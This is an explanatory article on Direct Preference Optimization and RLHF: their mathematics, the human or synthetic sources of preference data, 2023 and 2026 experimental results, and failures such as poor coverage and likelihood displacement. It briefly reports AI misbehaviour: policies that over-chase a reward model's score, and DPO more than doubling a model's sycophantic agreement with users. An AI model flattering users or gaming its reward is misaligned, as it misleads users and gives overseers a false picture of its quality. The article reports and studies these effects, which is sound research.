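# Direct Preference Optimization and the gap between synthetic and real-world preference data

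## What preference tuning is and which parts of its data can be synthetic

Preference tuning is a stage of training in which a large language model learns from comparisons between answers to the same request, with one answer marked as better. It usually follows a stage in which the model learns to copy example answers, and it shapes much of the tone and helpfulness of modern chatbots. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), introduced in May 2023, made preference tuning much simpler by training the model directly on the comparisons, without a separate scoring model or reinforcement learning. People supplied the comparisons at first, but other language models now write most of the answers and often judge which is better. The finished model still has to work on text that people write, so it matters in practice whether what it learns from model-written text carries over, and this is still an open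 question.

### From copying answers to comparing them

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Multiplying these probabilities along a whole answer gives the probability of that answer. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write this as

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

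where x is the prompt, y the answer and y_t its t-th token. The letter π stands for "policy", the term in reinforcement learning for a rule that gives each possible action a probability. Here the action is a complete answer, so the language model is itself the policy.

After pretraining on web text, a model only continues documents. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows how Llama 3.1 405B at this stage continues a half-sentence about who was US president in 2006. It names George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has also gone through the later training stages, replies in two sentences and stops.

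Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the first part of that work. Developers gather prompts with good answers and train the model to raise the probability of each token in those answers. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the standard recipe, used roughly 10,000 examples, mostly from human writers, while Tülu 3 used about a million, mostly from other models.

SFT needs someone who can write the ideal answer. Suppose a person asks why their basil keeps wilting although they water it every day. One reply explains that waterlogged roots also make a plant wilt, and suggests checking that the pot drains. Another gives a long, tidy list of tips on light, feeding and pruning, and recommends more water. Many people who could not have written the first reply can see that it is better. Lambert says one of the main reasons preference data works is that both people and models find it far easier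 to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one. The preferred answer does not have to be correct, as long as it is better than the alternative.

Training on comparisons can also improve a model when further imitation does not. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025), on a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives an example. More SFT on reasoning text from a strong outside model, Qwen3 32B, made the Olmo reasoning model worse. The developers then paired such text with answers from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B and trained on the pairs with DPO. At the 32-billion-parameter size, the score on the 2025 AIME mathematics contest rose from 66.2 to 70.7, but the score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 83.9 to 80.6.

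### RLHF in three steps

DPO simplifies an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF starts from a model already trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

In the first step of preference tuning, the model produces two answers to each prompt, and a person marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts for this step.

Next, developers fit a reward model to the pairs. This is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the reward, for a prompt and an answer. The link between rewards and choices comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each item a hidden strength, and the chance that one item beats another is its share of their combined strength. With strengths written as exponentials of rewards, the formula becomes

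$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

where y_c is the chosen answer and y_r the rejected one. If the drainage reply has a reward one point above the list of tips, the model predicts that a judge will choose it 73 percent of the time. Two points make it 88 percent, and equal rewards mean a coin toss. Only the difference counts, so adding a constant to every reward changes nothing. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability over all pairs, which pushes the rewards apart in the direction of the labels.

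The formula is convenient, but it greatly simplifies preferences by putting every answer to a prompt on one scale. If one gardener wants a brief answer and another wants a thorough one, the model treats their disagreement as noise.

The last step trains the policy by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a set of prompts (InstructGPT used 31,000), the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this goes wrong. The reward model is only a stand-in for human judgment, and a policy that chases its score too hard can end in repeated text, sudden changes of language or plain nonsense. So the objective contains a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

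$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy that is usually the SFT model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. One can estimate it by drawing many answers from the current policy, dividing each answer's probability under the policy by its probability under the reference model, and averaging the natural logarithms of these ratios. The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly. An answer that has become ten times as likely adds about 2.3 to the sum before averaging, so the penalty is largest where the policy now favors text that the reference model would hardly ever produce. The number β sets the weight of the penalty. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference model, while a small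 one lets it move further away to increase reward.

The usual algorithm for this step is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which limits how far any single update can move the policy. It also trains another network, the critic, to estimate the expected reward. Newer variants drop the critic, but all of these methods must keep generating and scoring new answers during training. DPO targets the same penalized objective without using a reward model or generating new answers during training.

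### Who writes the prompt, the answers and the label

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers, and a label marking the better answer. Each of these three parts can come from people or from a model, which makes eight combinations. A pair built on the basil question could be any of the eight.

| Prompt | Answers | Label | The basil question in this form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | People | People | A gardener posts the question on a forum, two members reply, and readers' votes favor one reply |
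| Person | People | Model | A language model picks the better of the two forum replies |
| Person | Model | Person | The gardener asks a chatbot, gets two replies and clicks on the better one |
| Person | Model | Model | Developers take the question from a chat log; two models answer it and a third ranks them |
| Model | People | People | A model invents a question about basil, two hired writers answer, and an annotator chooses |
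| Model | People | Model | The hired writers answer the invented question, and a model chooses |
| Model | Model | Person | Models supply the question and both answers, and an annotator chooses |
| Model | Model | Model | No person touches the pair at any point |

"Synthetic preference data" can mean any row but the top one. Real datasets crowd into a few of them.

The data in the all-human row comes from forums. Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) consists of Reddit questions with pairs of replies, and its creators inferred each preference from the votes. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) lists SHP at 385,000 examples and classes it as human-annotated. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which compares 14 preference datasets, classes its successor, SHP-2, as web-scraped. "Web-scraped" seems the better description,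 since a Reddit voter may not have read both replies, let alone compared them.

In most preference datasets called "human", people wrote the prompts and chose the labels, while models wrote the answers. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors type whatever they like, receive replies from two anonymous models and vote. HH-RLHF, from the AI company Anthropic, has about 158,000 pairs from labelers who talked with a model and picked one of two replies. Ivison and colleagues list both as human data, although models wrote the replies. Their collection also includes two versions of AlpacaFarm that differ only in the source of the preferences, which is people for one and OpenAI's GPT-4 for the other.

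UltraFeedback uses a model to produce the labels as well. Its prompts come from several existing collections, some of real users' messages and others of machine-written instructions. A range of models answered the prompts, and GPT-4 scored the answers on separate aspects such as helpfulness. A common way to turn the scores into pairs is to take the top-scoring answer as chosen and a random lower-scoring one as rejected. The version that Ivison and colleagues used has about 61,000 pairs. Lambert calls UltraFeedback the first prominent synthetic preference dataset and credits it with starting the spread of DPO.

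The preference data of Olmo 3 is a recent and much larger case. The set for its reasoning model has 200,000 prompts. About a fifth come from WildChat, a log of real conversations with ChatGPT, and roughly a tenth are tasks that a model wrote to suit invented personas. The rest come from about fifteen other collections, including UltraFeedback. The answers are entirely synthetic. The labels are also synthetic in a sense, because nobody compares the two answers. The developers assume that Qwen3 32B's answer is better than Qwen3 0.6B's, a heuristic they call delta learning. A second set of about 260,000 prompts serves the ordinary chat model. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), it contains 125,000 delta-learning pairs, 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations.

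Developers can also build a pair in a way that determines its label, without a human or AI judge. For example, they might ask a model the basil question twice, once requiring a reply under fifty words, and mark the reply to that stricter request as chosen.

Much of the shift toward the synthetic data lower in the table is due to cost. By Lambert's figures for 2026, one human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while a label from a strong model costs less than a cent. Large AI companies still buy human comparisons and guard them as a competitive advantage. Such data is scarce elsewhere, and no open model has yet come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

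### Three ways for training data to miss its target

Natural text is text that people wrote for their own purposes, such as a forum post, an email or a question to a chatbot, as opposed to text generated to train a model. The source domain is the kind of text developers tune a model on, and the target domain is the kind they then test or use it on. The generalization gap is the model's score on the source domain minus its score on the target domain. If a gardening assistant tuned on machine-written questions answers 80 percent of new machine-written questions well but only 65 percent of real forum posts, its gap is 15 points. A method that lowers the source score to 65 would close the gap without improving the answers to real posts. Any report of the gap therefore has to include the target score.

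Each part of the preference pair can open such a gap.

The prompts used in training may differ from those people write in use. A model asked for a question about basil will probably produce a complete, well-spelled sentence about common causes of wilting, while a real person may type "basil dying AGAIN, i water it every day??" and leave out the size of the pot. For SFT, Lambert advises choosing prompts close to the tasks the model will face. The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. When Ivison and colleagues matched the prompts in PPO training more closely to a mathematics test, mathematics scores improved, but targeted prompts did little or nothing for the average across all their tests.

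**Answers.** The model being tuned may never write anything like the answers in its training pairs. Researchers call answers sampled from that model on-policy, and answers from another model or from people off-policy. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) uses separate symbols for the policy that generated the pairs and the reference model, since the two can differ. In Olmo 3, for example, both answers in a delta-learning pair come from Qwen models. RLHF with PPO reduces the problem because the policy trains on new answers it generates itself, although the reward model may then have to score text unlike any it was fitted to. Standard DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs and doesn't generate new answers.

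**Labels.** The judge, whether human or model, may have different preferences from the eventual users. Using human labels doesn't prevent this. Ivison and colleagues applied DPO to Tülu 2 13B, which had scored 91.8 on their safety tests after SFT. Training on Chatbot Arena votes from 2023 lowered the score to 67.3, and training on votes from 2024 instead lowered it to 58.1. They suspect that the site's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic replies. That is plausible, but the prompts and answers on Chatbot Arena also differ from those in the other datasets, so the votes may not explain the whole drop. Model judges have failings too, and these are harder to average out because they tend to be more consistent than human ones.

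None of these mismatches corresponds exactly to the division between human and synthetic data. SHP has natural prompts, human replies and human votes, yet every answer in it is off-policy for a language model. If the model being trained answers real users' questions twice and another model ranks the results, the answers and labels are synthetic, but the prompts are natural and the answers are exactly on-policy. An experiment that swaps a wholly human dataset for a wholly synthetic one changes the prompts, answers and labels at once, so it cannot identify which change caused a difference in the final score.

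## How DPO replaces the reward model and reinforcement learning

After fitting a reward model, developers who use RLHF still have to search for a policy that scores well on it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) builds on the known mathematical result that this search has an exact solution, which ties each reward function to a single best policy. Developers can therefore fit the policy directly to the preference pairs, which also fits a reward model.

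### From the RLHF objective to a loss on pairs

Take the penalized objective of RLHF for a single prompt x. The KL divergence is an average over the policy's own answers, so the reward and the penalty fit inside one average:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right].$$

Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum. Writing r/β as the logarithm of exp(r/β) then puts everything into one fraction:

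$$\min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big)} \right].$$

This is almost a KL divergence between the policy and the denominator. The trouble is that the denominator is not a probability distribution, because its values over all possible answers don't add up to one. Dividing it by their sum, known as the partition function, repairs that:

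$$Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big), \qquad \pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big).$$

The quantity to minimize is now KL(π‖π\*) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is π\*. It is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward, then rescaled so the probabilities sum to one.

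Suppose the model could give only two replies to the question about the wilting basil. The reference model gives the drainage reply a probability of 20 percent and the list of tips 80 percent. The drainage reply has a reward of 1 and the list has a reward of 0. With β at 1, the drainage reply's weight is 0.2 × 2.72, or 0.54, and the list's weight stays at 0.8. Z is the sum of the two weights, 1.34, so the best policy gives the drainage reply a probability of 40 percent. That probability rises to 65 percent with β at 0.5 and 99.98 percent with β at 0.1.

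Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real model, because it is a sum over all possible answers of every length. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 different answers of 100 tokens alone. The formula for the best policy therefore had little practical use.

DPO gets around this by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

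In the basil example with β at 1, the first term is 0.70 for the drainage reply and −0.30 for the list. The second term is 0.30 for both, which gives back the rewards of 1 and 0. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Since Z(x) is the same for both answers, it cancels:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} \right).$$

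Everything on the right is now a probability that a language model can compute. DPO puts the policy in training, π_θ, in the place of π\* (θ stands for the network's weights) and minimizes the negative log-probability of the choices in the data:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(m)\big], \qquad m = s(y_c) - s(y_r), \qquad s(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_{\theta}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

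Here s(y) is the implicit reward of an answer, which is β times the log-ratio of its two probabilities. The margin, m, is the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's. DPO uses the same loss that developers use to fit a reward model in RLHF, but replaces the reward model's output with the implicit reward.

Rafailov and colleagues proved that forcing rewards into the form of a log-ratio loses nothing relevant. If two reward functions differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, they predict the same choices and have the same best policy. Each family of such functions contains exactly one that is β times a log-ratio, provided that the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero. However, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, preference data can identify rewards only up to a shift for each prompt. So if an answer about basil has an implicit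 reward of 2 and an answer about tax law has 1, that doesn't mean the first answer is better.

### What one training step does

To compute the loss for a pair, the training program needs the log-probability of each answer under the policy and under the reference model. Suppose β is 0.1, and the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −38. It finds the rejected answer about seven times as likely. The policy starts as an exact copy, so both log-ratios are zero, the predicted chance that a judge prefers the chosen answer is one half, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. Every pair starts there, however good or bad its answers. Some steps later, the policy has moved to −38 and −44:

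| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, reference model | −40 | −38 |
| Log-probability, policy | −38 | −44 |
| Log-ratio | 2 | −6 |
| Implicit reward (β = 0.1) | 0.2 | −0.6 |

The margin is 0.8, the predicted chance is 69 percent, and the loss is about 0.371. The chosen answer has become seven times as likely and the rejected answer four hundred times less likely, so most of the margin comes from lowering the probability of the rejected answer. A policy with log-probabilities of −41 for the chosen answer and −47 for the rejected one would have the same loss, even though it made both answers less likely than at the start.

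The gradient gives the direction of each update:

$$\nabla_{\theta} \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[ w\, \nabla_{\theta} \log \frac{\pi_{\theta}(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\theta}(y_r \mid x)} \right], \qquad w = \sigma(-m),$$

where m is the margin. Training steps against the gradient, which pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up and the rejected answer's down. The factor w is a weight between 0 and 1. In the example it starts at 0.5 and has fallen to 0.31 by the time the margin is 0.8. At a margin of 5 it would be below 0.01, while for a pair that the implicit reward ranks the wrong way round by 2 it would be 0.88. Training effort thus goes mainly to pairs that the policy has not yet learned to order.

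Without this weight, the method can fail. Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, an older technique that raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one but has no such weight. The summaries of Reddit posts it produced began with a word or two that made sense, then kept repeating "when".

β sets how much margin the policy gains by moving away from the reference model. The two log-ratios in the table differ by 8, so a β of 0.5 would give a margin of 4. The loss and the weight would both be 0.018, and this pair would barely change the policy any further. At that β, a difference of only 1.6 would give a margin of 0.8. A large β therefore keeps the policy close to the reference model, as it does in RLHF. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization.

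DPO controls the distance from the reference model less directly than reinforcement learning does. In *Lecture 6* of his post-training course, Lambert describes DPO's final distance as static, since the dataset and β determine it in advance. Online reinforcement learning applies the distance penalty to newly sampled answers, and some runs adjust its strength during training. In practice, DPO users also control the distance by stopping early. The *Olmo 3* developers trained for a single pass and searched over learning rates and dataset sizes, because they found that training on too much data hurt the result.

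### What the equivalence with RLHF assumes

The derivation shows that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum, but only under certain conditions, as the title of *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) indicates.

DPO assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model for some reward function. If a majority prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no reward function can reproduce the pattern. RLHF with an ordinary reward model has the same limit. DPO also has difficulty with small samples. If 69 percent of a large group choose the drainage reply, the loss for that pair is lowest at a margin of 0.8, which gives training a natural place to stop. But most datasets have only one label per pair, so the observed share is 100 percent and the loss for that pair keeps falling however large the margin grows.

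The network being trained must also be flexible enough to represent the best policy. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) formally assumes this and calls it "realizability". A network uses the same weights for every prompt, so it can't adjust each answer's probability independently. When the best reward or the best policy can't be represented, RLHF and DPO can produce different policies. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) proved that either method can then perform better, depending on whether the reward model or the policy is the worse fit. They also constructed a case in which the true reward is sparse (it depends on only a few features) and RLHF needs significantly fewer samples than DPO to recover it. A reward model can therefore be useful even when both methods would reach the same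 result with unlimited data.

Finally, the pairs have to cover the answers that matter, because the DPO loss contains only the probabilities of answers in the dataset. If no pair contains anything like a reply to the basil question that recommends a stronger fertilizer, the loss has no term that would stop that reply from becoming more likely. In RLHF, the penalty applies to whatever the policy writes during training, which could include that reply.

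In the procedure Rafailov and colleagues described, developers sample both answers from the reference model and then have people label them, which largely meets this condition. They expected developers would often want to reuse public datasets instead. When the model that produced a dataset's answers is unavailable, they recommended first fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen answers, so that it at least gives them reasonable probabilities. Pairs written by other models fit this assumption least well, and the resulting failures are a large part of the case against synthetic data.

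### Cost and moving parts

| | RLHF with PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Networks to train | Reward model, then policy and critic | Policy |
| Frozen networks in the last step | Reward model and reference model | Reference model |
| Generation during training | New answers for every batch | None |
| Prompts without labels | Usable in the last step | Not usable |
| Limit on distance from the reference model | Penalty on freshly sampled answers | Follows from the pairs and β |

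The DPO loss takes about four lines of code. Because the reference model never changes, a developer can compute its log-probabilities once and store them. Lambert estimates that this cuts peak memory use by about half.

DPO saves the most computation by not generating answers during training. A language model has to write an answer one token at a time, but it can compute the probability of a finished answer in one pass. *Olmo 3* describes a recent example of reinforcement learning, in which the developers of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model used seven multi-GPU machines to write answers and two to update the weights. They estimate that writing took about 14 times as much computing power as updating. In a typical run, a training step lasted about 1,000 seconds, of which the update took 125.

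For comparison, *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect whether a text was in a model's training data, repeated the DPO stage of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 chat model on eight GPUs. The comparison somewhat overstates how much compute DPO saves, because the reasoning model writes answers that average more than 10,000 tokens, and because another model had to use compute to write DPO's answers beforehand. But developers only need to generate those answers once and can reuse the pairs in any number of runs, so trying out different settings takes much less compute.

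### The experiments of 2023

The original tests used models of up to 6 billion parameters, small even then, and three tasks.

The first task was to continue a film review in a positive tone, using synthetic preference data. GPT-2-large, fine-tuned on IMDb reviews, wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 openings. A sentiment classifier scored them, which gave six preference pairs per opening. Because the classifier served as the true reward, Rafailov and colleagues could measure exactly how much reward each method gained at a given KL divergence from the reference model. Across 22 training runs with different settings, DPO earned the highest reward at every divergence. It also beat a version of PPO that used the classifier itself as its reward. Both methods have the same optimum, so PPO's lower reward here must come from the difficulty of reaching it.

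The team tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to summarize Reddit posts. The human preferences came from an earlier project, whose labelers had compared summaries by a different but similarly trained model. GPT-4 judged each method's summaries against human-written ones. At sampling temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next token, DPO won about 61 percent of comparisons with β barely tuned, and PPO won about 57 percent. At higher temperatures, which make the choice of tokens more random, PPO's performance could fall to the level of the untuned GPT-J, while DPO's dropped much less.

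In a direct comparison of DPO and PPO, the result depended on the judge and the judge's instructions. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries 58 percent of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 54 percent of the time when its instructions asked for a summary that was both precise and concise, but only 47 percent when they asked which summary covered the important points better.

The third task was dialogue, using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose answers beat the dataset's own chosen answers, as judged by GPT-4. It did about as well as sampling 128 answers and using a reward model to pick the best. The comparison with PPO is weak, though. The team used a publicly available PPO model and could not find a prompt or temperature at which it beat untuned Pythia, which is better evidence about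 that particular model than about PPO.

The team also tested how well the policies they had trained on Reddit posts transferred to new text by having them summarize news articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset without more training. GPT-4 again compared the output with the dataset's own summaries.

| Win rate against the dataset's summaries | Reddit posts, temperature 0 | News, temperature 0 | News, temperature 0.25 |
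|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 61% | 36% | 31% |
| PPO | 57% | 26% | 23% |

DPO's lead grew from 4 points to 10, although PPO had trained on extra unlabeled Reddit posts that DPO could not use. This is some evidence that training without an explicit reward model does not make a policy more brittle. At temperature 0, the apparent generalization gap is 25 points for DPO and 31 for PPO. Part of that gap may not be due to poor transfer, because the reference summaries also changed, and those in the news dataset may have been better. The experiment did not include a model tuned on news preferences, which would have shown how high a score was possible. The shift was also from one kind of natural text to another, with human labels throughout, so it can't show what happens when a policy moves from synthetic prompts to natural ones.

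Rafailov and colleagues called the result initial evidence and asked for a fuller study of how DPO generalizes out of distribution, meaning to inputs unlike its training data, compared with methods that learn an explicit reward. They also asked whether a DPO policy could label its own answers to new prompts to make use of unlabeled text. Later studies addressed the first question with domain-shift tests, and several proposals for closing the gap build on the second.

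### Variants of the loss

The simplicity of DPO made it easy to modify, and dozens of variants appeared within two years.

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) addresses the margin's unlimited growth by penalizing the squared distance between the difference of the two log-ratios and a fixed target, 1/(2β). At β = 0.1 the target is 5, so IPO would push the difference in the worked example down from 8 toward 5.

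Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains on single answers marked good or bad instead of pairs, so it can use data such as a log of thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Its loss is based on Kahneman and Tversky's theory of how people weigh gains against losses.

Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) combines preference tuning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) by adding a term to the SFT loss that favors the chosen answer over the rejected one. It needs no reference model.

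In the original DPO loss, each log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so a long answer can build up a large implicit reward from many tiny changes in token probabilities. Length-normalized DPO divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the answer. SimPO, a related method, also averages over tokens, but it drops the reference model and requires the chosen answer's reward to exceed the rejected answer's by a set amount.

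Averaging changes the meaning of β, so values from two papers are comparable only if both use the same form of the loss. If both answers in the worked example had 200 tokens, the difference of 8 would shrink to 0.04 per token, and β = 0.1 would turn it into a margin of 0.004. The run in *WildTrace* used a β of 5. In the original loss, that value would keep the policy very close to the reference model, but in the averaged version it allows far more movement.

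None of these changes has displaced the original. Lambert thinks the choice of algorithm matters far less than the base model and the data.

### Where DPO stands in 2026

When DPO appeared, many groups outside the large companies were struggling to reproduce RLHF. Researchers didn't find data and settings that made DPO work well until the autumn of 2023, when the chat models Zephyr and Tülu 2 made it the default for open models. In 2024, Meta tuned Llama 3 in six rounds, using DPO and no online reinforcement learning.

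The Olmo 3 models show what the method still contributes. Their developers run SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answer, for instance by running code against tests. For the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, *Olmo 3* compares the stages separately and together:

| Training stages | Average of ten tests | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | IFEval (precise instructions) |
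|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
| SFT + DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| SFT + RLVR | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| SFT + DPO + RLVR | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

These are single runs, and the 0.8-point difference between the averages for DPO alone and RLVR alone is too small to rank the two. Combining them gives the highest average, but DPO slightly lowers the IFEval score whether or not RLVR follows.

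In the 32-billion-parameter chat model, Olmo 3.1 Instruct, the stages have more distinct effects. DPO raised the score on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges chat answers, from 42.2 to 69.7, and the reinforcement learning that followed lowered it to 59.8. On AIME 2025, DPO raised the score from 8.2 to 23.3, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 57.9. DPO can also add faults that later training does not remove. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that DPO more than doubled the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users, and that the increase persisted through RLVR.

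Training stages interact in ways that are hard to plan for. In Geng and Lambert's *Research in the Wild* (2026), a set of slides on moving preference-tuning research into Olmo 3, one SFT model scored below another before DPO but far above it afterward. Choosing the best model at each stage can therefore lead to a worse final model.

The largest companies have shifted their emphasis to reinforcement learning. In his November 2026 talk *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert showed estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI together divide their computing power. By these estimates, the share for pretraining fell from 67 percent to 7 between early 2024 and late 2026, while the share for post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5 percent to 55. Lambert dates the central role of large-scale reinforcement learning in training recipes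 to January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. In the 2026 recipes, developers train many specialist models, each with its own reinforcement learning, and then train one general model to match the specialists on answers the general model writes itself. Lambert still includes preference tuning as one of three basic kinds of post-training, and a diagram in the talk lists DPO, PPO and rejection sampling as ways to do it.

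Finbarr Timbers, who worked with Lambert on Olmo 3, told him in the Interconnects podcast *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* that DPO starts to disappear from the leading recipes after R1, with Olmo 3 as an exception. Timbers said other developers now put preferences into the reward for reinforcement learning. Lambert notes that NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 still combines DPO with a related loss and that Liquid AI's LFM2 uses the length-normalized version. He concludes that DPO leads to a good model but not to the best one.

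On the podcast, Lambert suggested that Olmo still benefits from DPO because its SFT data comes largely from other companies' models, mainly Qwen and DeepSeek, and is far from what Olmo's base model would write. Imitating that data would leave small flaws that DPO helps correct. Companies that build their SFT data from their own models' answers would have fewer of these flaws and so gain less from DPO. If Lambert is right, DPO is now most useful to developers who rely heavily on text from other models, who are also the most exposed to the mismatches that such text brings. Timbers suspected that fashion explains part of the decline. He pointed out that NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super had gained a great deal from a traditional RLHF stage after most developers had stopped using one.

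## What goes wrong when the model did not write its own training pairs

The DPO loss depends only on the answers in the dataset, so training acts on the kind of text users will see if the policy wrote those answers. Answers written by another model may mostly be text that the policy would hardly ever produce, in which case any change in what the policy does write is a side effect.

### Answers that appear in no pair

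Take the reply that recommends a stronger fertilizer as a third possible answer to the basil question. The dataset has one pair for this prompt, with the drainage reply as chosen and the list of tips as rejected. Two very different policies fit that pair equally well:

| | Reference model | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drainage reply (chosen) | 20% | 35% | 7.8% |
| List of tips (rejected) | 70% | 55% | 12.2% |
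| Fertilizer reply (in no pair) | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| DPO loss at β = 1 | 0.693 | 0.371 | 0.371 |
| KL divergence from the reference model | 0 | 0.06 | 1.38 |

Policy A moves probability from the tips to the drainage reply. Policy B recommends fertilizer four times out of five and gives the drainage reply less than half as often as before training. Both have the same DPO loss because it depends only on how much the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's has changed. RLHF would distinguish the two policies by their KL penalties and the reward model's score for the fertilizer reply.

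With DPO, the starting point and how the network shares weights between answers determine which of these policies training reaches. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes much of DPO's over-optimization to this range of possible policies and proposes an extra loss term to narrow it.

Researchers use the word coverage for how well the answers in a dataset represent those that the best policy would give. A simple measure is the largest ratio between the two probabilities,

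$$C = \max_{y} \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)},$$

where π\* is the best policy and μ is the distribution the dataset's answers came from. A large C means poor coverage. If the best policy gives the drainage reply 40 percent of the time and the source model gives it 20 percent of the time, that reply contributes a ratio of 2. If the source model gives it once in a thousand answers, the ratio is 400, and a thousand pairs will contain the reply about twice. If the source never gives it, C is infinite, and no number of pairs will help. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* uses a finer measure, based on how much the answers vary in their features, which is never larger than this ratio. When another language model wrote the answers, the coverage that counts is that model's.

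### Likelihood displacement

In the earlier worked example, training moved the chosen answer's log-probability from −40 to −38 and the rejected answer's from −38 to −44, giving a loss of 0.371. Ending at −42 and −48 would give the same loss, but the chosen answer would be only about one-seventh as likely as before training.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, used the name likelihood displacement for cases where training lowers the loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the chosen answers. Since probabilities sum to one, any probability the pair loses must go to other answers. Razin and colleagues call the result benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, for example because they say the same thing in other words, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

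The simplest experiment trained a model on a single prompt with one-token answers. The prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. In the table, the final probability is the lowest that the chosen token reached during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Chosen and rejected token | Probability of the chosen token | Some of the tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
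| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes |

In the first three rows, the two tokens have similar meanings, and probability moved to tokens with a different or opposite meaning. In the last row, the two tokens are opposites, and most of the gain in probability went to other spellings of "Yes", which is harmless.

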